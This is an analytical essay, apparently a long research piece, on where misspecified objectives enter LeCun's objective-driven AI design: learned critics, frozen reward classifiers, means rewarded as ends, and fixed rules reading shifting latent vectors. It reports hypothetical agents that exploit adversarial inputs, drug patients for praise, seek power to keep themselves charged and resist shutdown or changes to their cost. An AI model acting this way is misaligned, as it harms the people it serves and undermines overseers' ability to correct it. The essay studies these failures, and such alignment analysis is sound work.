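# Learned critics and hardwired costs: where misspecified objectives enter objective-driven AI

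## What an objective-driven agent is, and its two kinds of cost

Objective-driven AI is a design for artificial agents that choose what to do by planning. The agent uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict the results of different courses of action. It gives each predicted result a numerical cost and carries out the course of action with the lowest cost. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has promoted the design since 2022, first as chief AI scientist at Meta and now at his own company, AMI Labs.

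The cost has two parts. Designers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and learning does not change it. It holds the agent's basic drives and is the natural place for safety rules. The second part, the critic, is a trained network that predicts the future intrinsic cost. Proponents claim that because the intrinsic cost is hardwired, the agent stays within its safety rules by construction, not because it happened to learn good habits in training. Whether that claim holds depends on how well the hardwired part is connected to the learned parts around it.

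The main account of the design is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which LeCun calls a position paper rather than a technical one. He does not claim to have originated its ingredients. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) had already presented an agent whose objective was partly "hardwired and immutable" and partly trainable.

### The modules

LeCun's agent has six modules. One of them, the encoder (which he calls the perception module), takes sensor data x, such as camera images and joint readings, and estimates the current state of the world, s[0] = Enc(x). This estimate is a latent representation, a long vector of numbers whose coordinates have no human-assigned meaning. No single coordinate stands for "there is a person in the room". If the vector contains that information, it is spread across many numbers in a pattern that would probably be different after a second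 training run.

The agent works with such vectors instead of camera images because most of the detail in a video frame is unpredictable, so nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all the frames that might come next (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). LeCun's answer, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains an encoder together with a predictor so that the representation keeps as much information about the input as it can while dropping whatever can't be predicted. He compares it to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and leaves out the position of every molecule. The difficulty in training is "collapse", where the encoder ignores its input and outputs a constant, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

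The agent's world model is the predictor, which estimates the next state from a state and an action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). It can predict many steps ahead by taking its own output as input. Other researchers use "world model" for other things, including video games that a user can walk around in. LeCun defines it as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). In the 2022 design, the world model also fills in facts about the present that the sensors missed, and it should be able to produce several plausible futures when the outcome is uncertain.

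The cost module takes a current or predicted state and returns one number, which LeCun calls the agent's energy or "discomfort". The planner (his "actor") searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit a given task, for example by changing the weight of each term in the cost.

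LeCun requires every module to be differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The planner can chain these calculations together to find how a small change in an action would raise or lower the final cost, so it can improve a plan step by step instead of guessing. Differentiability also lets training signals from the cost flow back into the world model and the encoder.

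### What goes into the cost

LeCun gives the cost of a state s as a sum of the intrinsic cost (IC) and the critic, which he also calls the trainable cost (TC):

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Each of the two is itself a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The configurator sets the weights u and v. What stays fixed for the life of the agent is therefore each intrinsic rule ICᵢ, while the force of that rule can vary from task to task. For a plan T steps long, the planner adds up the cost of every predicted state:

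F(x) = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Some of LeCun's examples of intrinsic terms are close to direct sensor readings, such as excessive force on a limb, dangerous heat or a low battery. Others are drives that help the agent learn, such as curiosity or, in a legged robot, a reward for standing up. Some are social. The agent might find praise from humans rewarding and their pain unpleasant, or its energy might fall when it perceives joy in people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" to the list. This is the nearest thing in these early accounts to a guardrail, which is a cost term or constraint meant to rule out harmful plans whatever the task.

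The critic's main job is to predict long-term outcomes, so that the agent need not run its slow world model far into the future. It also supplies learned costs for subgoals. The configurator can switch on a term that is low when a particular intermediate state has been reached. LeCun also allows for critic terms that the agent learns by watching an expert and inferring the expert's objective. The trained part of the cost may therefore determine a fair amount of what the agent pursues at a given time.

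LeCun argues for specifying behaviour in this way partly because writing an objective is easier than programming a complete behaviour. He also argues that it is more robust, because a preordained behaviour fails when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can find another way to satisfy it. This is a good argument, but the same flexibility is a risk if the objective is a slightly wrong description of what the designers wanted. The agent may then satisfy it in a way that they never thought of and do not want. An objective is misspecified if its optimum differs from what the designers wanted, whether somebody wrote it by hand or a network learned it.

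### One planning cycle

Suppose a household robot's task is to put away a bread knife lying on the kitchen table. Someone is standing between the table and the knife block, and a toddler is playing on the floor.

The cycle begins when the encoder turns the camera images into s[0], and the cost module computes and stores the cost of that state. The planner then proposes a sequence of actions, such as gripping the knife, turning, and rolling forward. Starting from s[0], the world model predicts the state after each action as a latent vector, without generating an image of the kitchen. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores. The planner changes the sequence to lower the total, and the simulation and scoring repeat until the total stops falling by much.

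Three candidate plans might have the following costs. The figures are invented, and all weights are 1. Each entry is a sum over the predicted states, and the critic's forecast covers what happens after the plan ends.

| Plan | Intrinsic cost: blade close to a person | Critic: knife not yet put away | Critic: forecast of later intrinsic cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the knife block, past the person | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
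| Round the table to the knife block | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Into the nearest drawer, within the toddler's reach | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The robot goes round the table. The hardwired term rules out the first plan. The robot rejects the drawer plan only because the critic forecasts a high cost, since nothing bad happens within the few seconds that the world model simulates.

The robot then performs only the first action, or the first few, before looking again and replanning, so if the person steps aside, the next cycle can take account of it. Engineers have controlled machinery this way for decades and call it model-predictive control. LeCun makes the same comparison and says the difference from the classical version is that here "the world model and the cost function are learned". Finally, the memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve as training data for the critic.

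Planners that use a learned forecast commonly add it once, at the last predicted state, to account for everything beyond the end of the plan. LeCun's formula instead adds the critic's output at every predicted state. If the critic is wrong about a whole region of states and the plan stays in that region, the total includes an error from each of the T predicted states.

Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with. LeCun therefore describes a second way of acting, which he calls Mode-1 after the fast "System 1" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman; the planning cycle is Mode-2. In Mode-1, a trained network called the policy maps the present state straight to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). The agent can train the policy to imitate its own planned actions, much as a learner driver's deliberate movements become habits. In Mode-1, the agent uses neither the world model nor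 the cost to choose an action. A robot that has put away a thousand knives may put away the next one without first computing how close the blade will come to anyone. Its safety rules then affect the action only through the earlier planned actions that the policy learned to imitate.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a high score, called its reward. Cost is reward with the sign reversed. In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward from the environment after it acts. LeCun's agent instead computes its cost internally, from its own estimate of the state, and can do so for states that have not happened yet. This makes planning possible. LeCun also considers it a safety advantage, because an agent without a model can find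 out how an action affects its cost only by trying variations in the real world, which he calls slow and potentially dangerous.

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onward. A chess program uses one when it judges a position to be good twenty moves before the game ends. The critic is the counterpart of a value function, and LeCun (2022) labels the trainable cost "Equivalent to a critic in RL" in slides from April 2022. The simplest critic in his paper predicts the intrinsic cost at one later moment, while more elaborate ones predict a sum of future intrinsic costs that gives less weight to later ones. Both kinds learn from states the agent has visited or simulated and the intrinsic costs that followed.

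Any trained component can receive input unlike the data it learned from, which researchers call out-of-distribution input. For a robot, everyday changes can be enough to produce it. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) mentions a change in the lighting, an object that weighs less than expected and a familiar task in a different room. A network still outputs a number for such input, but that number may have little to do with the correct value.

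The result is usually incompetence, as when the robot drops the cup. Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. For example, a robot that learned to tidy in homes where every knife block stood beside the sink might, in a new home, skillfully carry knives to the sink and leave them there. Both "take knives to the block" and "take knives to the sink" fit its training, and the robot learned the wrong one, even though the reward may have been correct throughout. Hardwiring the objective looks like a remedy, since an agent that has its objective as a fixed formula doesn't have to infer it from examples.

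### The safety claim

In the 2022 paper, LeCun states briefly that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This is more a design requirement than an argument that the design is safe. It addresses the danger that an agent's basic drives will change over time, but not whether those drives were right to begin with.

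In January 2024, LeCun listed "Systems that are controllable & safe" among the things that advanced machine intelligence needs, and added "By design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). He was criticising large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, whose makers train them first on a lot of text and then adjust them with examples of good answers and with human ratings. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that people can ask endless questions, so however many the makers cover in fine-tuning, there is a long tail of others on which the system may produce nonsense. He is talking there about competence, but the same reasoning supports his view of safety, because fine-tuning shapes behaviour on the examples it covers, while an explicit cost applies to every plan the agent evaluates, including unfamiliar ones.

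LeCun restated the idea in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that AI systems would need something like maternal instincts if people were to survive them. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes his post, which said that AI systems should be hardwired to act only "towards completing objectives we give them", within guardrails. He named two high-level guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, and said that many simple ones would also be needed. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples, not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared all these guardrails to the instincts and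 drives that evolution hardwired into animals, including the drive to care for their young, which in many species extends to helpless creatures of other kinds.

In a February 2026 exchange with Yoshua Bengio, his fellow 2018 Turing Award laureate, LeCun said that such a system necessarily respects its guardrails, by construction. He has also compared making AI safe to making aircraft safe. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails to reach similar safety through careful engineering and regulation.

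The published equations do not fully support the phrase "by construction". A guardrail in the 2022 design is one term in a weighted sum, so a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh it, and the configurator can lower its weight. A hard constraint, which discards any plan that breaks the rule, would come closer to what LeCun says. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the plans that the agent evaluates, which leaves out Mode-1, and would apply only to the outcomes that the world model predicts for those plans. The comparison with aircraft seems more defensible, because specifying that an aircraft should not crash was not enough to make it safe, and engineers had to find out, part by part, how it could fail.

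LeCun's position still has some merit. Unlike a language model, an agent with an explicit cost module has a single place for a safety rule, where engineers can read, test and correct it.

### AMI Labs, and how far the work has got

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) recounts that LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after twelve years there. He is executive chairman of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is based in Paris. By April 2026, the company had announced raising over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026).

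AMI Labs describes itself as building "controllable and safe" systems that will use world models to plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails". The systems are intended for uses where reliability matters, including industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. The company does not explain in that description what form the guardrails take or how anyone would check them.

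The company also has no product to examine. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said at a conference in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to a TechCrunch report cited in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

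Published research on planners of this family is moving faster. In October 2026, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) introduced a JEPA that learns its representation, its world model and a generator of likely actions together. The same model can act directly or plan by sampling actions and evaluating their predicted results, which is close to LeCun's two modes. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate in visual planning from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, while planning about 32 times faster. Later that month, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study that, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), found that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. In November, NYU CDS described work by Ying Wang and collaborators, including LeCun, on a world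 model that responds during planning to mismatches between what it learned and what it encounters.

So the planning half of the design works increasingly well, at least on laboratory tasks, though more than half of the long ones still fail. The LeWAM figures measure whether the agent finishes its task and how quickly it plans, not whether a guardrail would hold. A better planner is also better at finding whatever plan happens to minimise its cost function.

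The robot with the bread knife shows how a trained critic could go wrong. If the critic learned only in homes without toddlers, it might forecast a cost of 1 for the low drawer instead of 7. The total for that plan would drop from 11 to 5, and the robot would leave the knife where the child can reach it, even though the hardwired cost hasn't changed. This raises the question of whether the trained critic brings back the problem that hardwiring was meant to prevent.

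Or suppose that the critic is right, but the person by the table is kneeling, half hidden, in a posture that was rare in the encoder's training data, and the latent vector contains almost no sign of them. The rule about blades and people now returns 0 instead of 6, so the total cost of the straight path falls from 12 to 6. That is lower than the cost of going around the table, so the robot takes the straight path and carries the knife past the person's face. The rule's formula is exactly as its designers left it, but its input comes from a learned network, so it is unclear in what sense the rule is hardwired.

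## The hardwired cost: what can be written down in advance

LeCun's 2022 paper describes the intrinsic cost in a few paragraphs and gives no code for it. It lists drives such as hunger and empathy together, although some drives would take one line of code and others nobody knows how to program.

### Sorting the drives by what it takes to code them

| Term in LeCun's lists | What the designers have to supply |
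|---|---|
| Low battery, excessive force, dangerous heat | A sensor and a threshold |
| Standing up | Joint angles and a tilt sensor, combined by geometry |
| Curiosity | A formula over the world model's prediction error or uncertainty |
| Seeking company, not running people over | A distance formula, plus something that recognises people |
| Human joy, pain and praise | Something that recognises another person's state, for which nobody has a formula |

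A battery term could be max(0, 0.2 − b), where b is the fraction of charge left. The cost is zero while the battery is at least a fifth full and rises as the charge drops below that. The threshold may be a bad choice, but an engineer can read the formula, test it on a bench and know what it will return for any charge.

Curiosity is harder to specify, but designers can still write it down. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun describes one form of it. The agent predicts how reliable its own predictions are, takes an action whose outcome it is unsure of, and corrects its model if the outcome surprises it. Eight-month-old infants do something similar when they throw toys off a highchair and watch them fall. After an action, the agent can measure its surprise as the prediction error, ‖s[t+1] − Pred(s[t], a[t])‖², and assign a low cost to a large error. During planning, it has no outcome to compare with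 its prediction, so it must estimate its uncertainty instead, for example from the disagreement among several predictors. The formula can stay the same for the agent's whole life while the predictors it uses keep learning.

LeCun counts "don't run people over" among the simple guardrails. The arithmetic is simple, but the rule requires the robot to identify people, and a range sensor only measures the distance to a surface. Designers could fully specify a cruder rule, such as stopping for anything within half a metre, but the robot would then also stop for objects such as curtains.

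No cruder rule can stand in for joy, pain or praise. People smile when they are embarrassed and cry at weddings, and nobody can write down "smile" as a formula over camera images anyway. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024) adds two guardrails that are even harder to write down. An agent should obey humans, but not if that would hurt other humans, "within limits". It would have to recognise an order, foresee the harm and know the limits.

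In such cases, engineers collect examples, have people label them, and train a network to reproduce the labels. They then stop training and freeze the network's weights to keep the intrinsic cost immutable. The agent can't change this term, just as it can't change the battery formula. But although the term is now hardwired, it was learned earlier, so it includes whatever mistakes training produced, unlike the battery threshold, which somebody chose directly.

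### Byrnes's frozen classifier

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to make brain-like AI safe, has tried to fill in the missing code. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects what the paper says about the intrinsic cost and guesses how a team might build the social part. He says openly that it is a guess and invites LeCun to correct it. The procedure has five steps:

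1. A robot with cameras and microphones moves about, perhaps at random, and records video.
2. Paid raters score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with humans? Are nearby humans feeling joy? Is the robot in human company? Is a human praising it? Is a human in pain?
3. The designers combine the five scores into a weighted average, with a negative weight on pain.
4. They train a deep network to predict the combined score for any frame.
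5. They freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost, next to the terms for the robot's own pain and curiosity. A high score counts as a low cost.

Byrnes then describes a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. The delirious patients praise and thank the robot for the drugs. Suppose, for simplicity, that the designers add up the first four scores and subtract the fifth. A family dinner where the robot serves the food and is occasionally thanked might score 8 + 8 + 10 + 3 − 1 = 28. The ward scores 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39, the highest total the rubric allows. Even if the raters and the network made no errors, the objective is misspecified because its optimum is something nobody wanted.

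Byrnes guesses that something in this general class of failures is "pretty likely", though he doesn't conclude that the robot would certainly go out and buy heroin. He notes that he isn't trying to get heroin himself. An agent likewise acts on what it expects to be rewarding, which depends on how its critic generalises. Designers could add a sixth question about restraint, but the new rubric would have its own optimum, which they would also have to anticipate.

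In his other case the network itself is wrong. The robot finds that films of happy people also raise the score, so it starts making its own. While changing the settings in the editing software, it discovers that certain textures make the score jump, although a human rater would see nothing special in them. These are adversarial examples, inputs that cause a network to produce a badly wrong output. The robot then has a reason to keep the film playing on a loop and to object when someone wants to switch it off.

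Freezing does not help, because a frozen network keeps every error it had when training stopped, and the agent can use the same error repeatedly. LeCun's requirement that all modules be differentiable may make such errors easier to find, because the planner improves a plan with the same kind of calculation that attackers use to construct adversarial examples.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader pointed out that the classifier in LeCun's design would read latent vectors instead of video frames. Byrnes accepts that this might ease one of the problems without removing it. Another reader suggested taking a network already trained on a lot of video and training a small classifier on a modest number of labelled clips. Byrnes agreed, but said that this was standard practice and not the difficult part. A third argued that mutability is a matter of degree, and that an immutable module can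 be thought of as "learning very slowly", from one version of the product to the next. That seems right to me as a description of the frozen classifier, and it means that engineers should ask the same questions about it as about any trained component, starting with what data it learned from.

A much better classifier is easier to imagine now than it was in 2023. The philosopher David Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes this as evidence that advanced systems need not misread a badly worded goal so disastrously. He accepts that rewards could be dramatically wrong if designers had to formalise and hard-code them, but sees no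 reason to assume that designers will have to do this.

LeCun's design does hard-code them, so Thorstad's reassurance doesn't directly apply. The designers could still borrow from it by freezing a language-and-vision model and using it as the judge inside the intrinsic cost. This judge would presumably give the drugged ward a terrible score. The film case is harder to fix because the judge would still be a network with fixed weights, and sensible answers to ordinary questions don't show how it would score inputs that a planner selected for their high scores.

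### Hunger, pain and curiosity as reasons to seek power

The designers might fall back on the terms they can write exactly. Byrnes argues that these cause their own problems, even if the code has no errors. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has resources and controls its situation. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

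Even if the hunger term measures the battery's charge correctly, an agent that can reason about people may realise that they might not want to recharge it. It can guard against this by sweet-talking them or, better, by making sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. The pain term gives it a similar reason to gain control over people who might damage it or fail to protect it. Curiosity gives it a reason to stop depending on people who might not offer it enough novelty.

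Byrnes considers deleting the three terms, but he argues that an agent without curiosity may not learn well enough to work, and that the goals people want it to have, such as designing a better solar cell, would give it the same reason to seek power. He also considers the argument that treating machines well would be enough, since humans feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be lovely colleagues. He answers that most humans also have innate motives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. Sociopaths get hungry and curious too, and being kind to them doesn't reliably make them kind.

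On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave a different reply to such worries, saying that AI systems won't want to dominate anyone because that desire has to be hardwired. He said baboons and wolves have it because they are social species, while orangutans, which he considers almost as smart as humans, do not. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that intelligence brings ambition, but it doesn't address Byrnes's argument, in which an agent acquires power to keep its battery full, despite having no desire for power itself.

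Thorstad's more relevant objection separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Byrnes's three cases support the first claim well and make mild versions of the second plausible, but they do not establish the third. A robot that finds its own way to a wall socket, for example, has become only slightly more independent, and most owners would welcome that.

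But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values. In LeCun's agent, those values would have to be terms in the cost, and they are the social terms nobody has a formula for. Byrnes's answer about sociopaths depends on the same terms. So I think the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can write these terms well enough, and give them enough weight, to restrain the drives that are easy to write.

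### Means that designers write down as ends

In Byrnes's argument, the agent seeks power as a means to an end its designers chose. Designers can also write a means into the cost as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small amount of this can ruin an agent's behaviour.

Unlike costs, higher rewards are better. The reward r(s) measures how good it is in itself to be in state s. V*(s) is the value function of an optimal agent, measured relative to its long-run average reward. Being in a dentist's chair has a high value despite its low reward, because treatment prevents later pain.

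The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state a reward of −1, and the terminal state a large reward, M. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability, ε. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal state, after which it always returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to enter the instrumental state and stay there forever, earning −1 per step.

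Suppose the designers give the instrumental state a reward of M/20 because it lies on the way to the goal. For example, let M = 100 and ε = 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 5 + 100 = 105 in misspecified reward, or about 1.03 per step. Staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the misspecified reward will therefore stay there and earn the lowest possible true reward.

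Marklund and colleagues define the mixture in general as

(1 − β)r + βV*

where β is the share of value that has leaked into the reward. They prove that for any fixed minimum share, however small, the agent ends up with the worst result, −1 per step, once M is large enough and ε small enough. In the case they plot, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, their definition implies that a β of about 13% is enough. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, about 2% will do.

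The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the researchers who proved it acknowledge that its definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some poor state on the way to them is easy to stay in. Some real agents have behaved like this. One agent, learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward function, had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it.

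In principle, LeCun's design separates means from ends, with the intrinsic cost corresponding to r and the critic to V*. But some of his intrinsic drives look like means. He writes that they may include drives "to help the agent learn basic skills or accomplish its missions", and he justifies curiosity by the variety of situations it gives the world model to train on. A hardwired drive to stand up amounts to a forecast that standing leads to good things later. The critic is meant to make such forecasts, and it can correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

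Still, some of these drives are more dangerous than others. A robot that delivers parcels is upright while it walks, so a reward for standing gives it no reason to stop working. That reward could cause trouble when the robot should crawl under a table or lie down in a charging dock. A drive to seek company is riskier. A robot has to be near people to find out what they need, but fetching it may mean leaving the room. If company lowers the cost, the robot may minimize its cost by staying with people all day and fetching nothing. The danger comes from rewarding a means that the agent has to give up to reach its goal, as in the three-state example.

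Designers have a good reason to reward means anyway, because frequent small rewards speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolutionary biologists explain hardwired desires for food and play in a similar way, since both relate to genetic fitness only indirectly. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. In its simplest form, it rewards the agent for changing state rather than for being in a state. The robot gains reward when it approaches people and loses the same amount when it leaves, so it gets no reward for staying near them. Each of LeCun's intrinsic terms scores a single state, so to use this remedy, designers would have to include the previous state in the description of the present one. Alternatively, the configurator could switch off a learning drive once the robot has learned the skill.

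Replacing Byrnes's rubric with a more natural question, such as which of two clips people prefer, would not help, because people choose based partly on what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, a common method of learning rewards from their choices recovers the value function itself, up to a constant. This is a mixture of 100%, which in the three-state example produces the worst policy whenever M is more than slightly above 1.

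### The turbojet reply

LeCun does not expect designers to get the cost right the first time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that there would be no single solution and no mathematical proof of safety. He expects that systems will sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, and that engineers will then correct it. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting it slightly wrong would kill everyone. He said that turbojets became extraordinarily reliable through decades of fine-tuning, without any general principle of turbojet safety, and that a better engine is also a safer one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post from 2023, quotes him as saying that worrying about superhuman AI alignment today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

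LeCun also relies on having many rules and applying them throughout the agent's planning. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, describes an agent that plans in layers, with a trip to Paris at the top and getting out of the office further down. The guardrails apply in every layer.

I find this convincing for the terms that need only a sensor and a threshold. An error in a force limit shows up in testing, and fixing it may only require changing a number. Such rules also give some protection when recognition fails, since a limit on how hard an arm may push works even if the robot hasn't noticed that it is pushing a person. Many means-and-ends failures would also be easy to spot; for example, an owner would complain about a robot that followed people around without helping them.

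LeCun's argument that objectives are easier to engineer than behaviours is less useful for working out how to write those objectives. Writing an objective for a robot that comforts people may be much less work than programming its every movement, but the designer still needs a way to specify comforting.

The comparison with engines is also weakest for the learned terms. A planner searches for states in which its cost reads low, for whatever reason, but an engine doesn't search for conditions in which its thermometer reads too low. Byrnes doubts that engineers could easily fix the film problem even with a test case running on their computers, because nobody knows how to make networks robust to inputs chosen to fool them. Marklund and colleagues raise a similar worry with an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for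 a short time, so it keeps prompting short attempts and never cures anyone. The provider would fix that, but the therapist might then settle on some other intermediate goal.

Iteration also requires that people notice the failures and survive them. LeCun expects that they will, because capabilities will grow gradually, through systems about as smart as a cat, and because well-behaved AI systems can police rogue ones. Byrnes thinks the order of the research matters more. If researchers solve everything except the intrinsic cost, they may learn how to build capable, callous agents before they learn how to build friendly ones. He compares this to planning to bioengineer a new intelligent species while treating whether it will care about humans as a detail to work out later.

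In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun still had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including a July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosed environments meant to contain the agents, and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He did not design these agents, and he may be right about the sandboxes. But an agent with a misspecified objective also does exactly what its designers asked, so better containment would not correct the objective.

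Correcting a guardrail also conflicts somewhat with LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be closed to outside modification. The obvious way to reconcile the two is to let only the makers change the cost, perhaps only between versions. The agent may still have a reason to prevent the change, because it scores its plans with its current cost, and a future in which engineers have replaced that cost will often score worse by that measure. Byrnes lists avoiding such changes among the things useful for almost any goal. LeCun would presumably answer with the guardrail about obeying humans, but somebody still has to work out how to write that guardrail.

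## Hardwired formulas that read learned representations

Even if nobody ever edits the intrinsic cost, what it penalises can change. In LeCun's design, this module reads the encoder's output, so the cost of a scene that produces sensor data x is

IC(Enc(x))

and the cost of the state predicted after an action a is IC(Pred(Enc(x), a)). The designers fix IC, but training produces Enc and Pred, and further training changes them. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20, locks the dial, and later replaces its Celsius sensor with one that reports Fahrenheit. The setting is still 20, but the heating now comes on only below about −7 °C.

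LeCun's paper allows the encoder to change in at least three ways. The encoder can keep learning from new data, and the configurator can adjust it to extract whatever matters for the current task. Training signals from the cost can also reach the encoder, so training can lower a scene's cost by changing how the scene is encoded. The paper requires only the intrinsic cost to be immutable.

### A rule and a rotation

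Real latent vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose engineers test a robot's encoder and find that the first coordinate is high when a blade is close to a person. They write the rule

IC(s) = 10 × max(0, s₁ − 0.5)

and fix it permanently. A scene with a knife near someone's arm has the vector (0.9, 0.1), so it costs 10 × 0.4 = 4. The robot then trains on another month of video, and this turns the latent space by 90 degrees, moving each point (s₁, s₂) to (−s₂, s₁).

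| Scene | Vector before | Cost before | Vector after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife near someone's arm | (0.9, 0.1) | 4 | (−0.1, 0.9) | 0 |
| Empty worktop | (0.1, −0.9) | 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | 4 |

The rule now penalises the empty worktop and not the knife. The rotation leaves the two scenes 1.28 apart and preserves the distance between every other pair. A training loss that depends only on distances between vectors therefore has exactly the same value, and engineers watching it would not notice the change. If the planner scores states by their distance from an encoded goal image, it would also reach its goals as well as before, because the goal's vector rotates with the others.

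This freedom to rotate is a proven property of one of the main ways to train a JEPA. The method, LeJEPA, pulls together the vectors of related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, and prevents collapse by keeping the overall distribution of vectors Gaussian, with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world with independent Gaussian variables z, such as positions and velocities, that change gradually and with some random noise. Let h(z) be the vector that the encoder produces when the world is in state z, and let z′ be the next state. They prove that the loss, the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², reaches its minimum exactly when

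h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is good news for prediction, because the vector then contains everything about z. But the loss is equally low for every Q, so it does not settle which coordinate carries which fact.

The same paper proves that an agent can plan as well with h(z) as with z if its costs are rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating a state never changes its cost. Any vector can be rotated into any other vector of the same length, so a rotation-invariant cost of a single state can depend only on the length of its vector. Length measures how far a scene is from the average scene, but not in what respect. The theorem therefore covers a rule against extreme situations in general, but not a rule against a particular danger, such as a guardrail about blades and people.

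A world model's predictor does not remove this freedom. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that perfect predictions stay perfect if every latent vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and the predictor p(z) is replaced with A p(A⁻¹z). If A is a rotation, even imperfect predictions keep the same squared error. They also trained pairs of JEPAs separately on different views of the same things. For toys photographed from angles 160 degrees apart, a fitted linear map from one model's vectors explained 89% of the variation in the other's, so the two models had learned much the same facts in different coordinates.

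The example probably exaggerates how suddenly a rotation would happen. A network that continues training starts from its old coordinates, and the loss doesn't favor rotating them by 90 degrees. But nothing keeps those coordinates fixed, and retraining from scratch could leave them at any angle.

The change doesn't have to be a rotation, either. The proof requires Gaussian variables, and a joint angle that returns to its starting point after a full turn isn't Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) argues that the distribution a JEPA aims for should match the geometry of such variables. In Klindt and colleagues' tests on a simulated two-joint arm, a linear function of the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation when they sampled the angles at random, but never more than 50% when the frames came from a trained agent's movements.

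### Missing facts and facts that nobody can find

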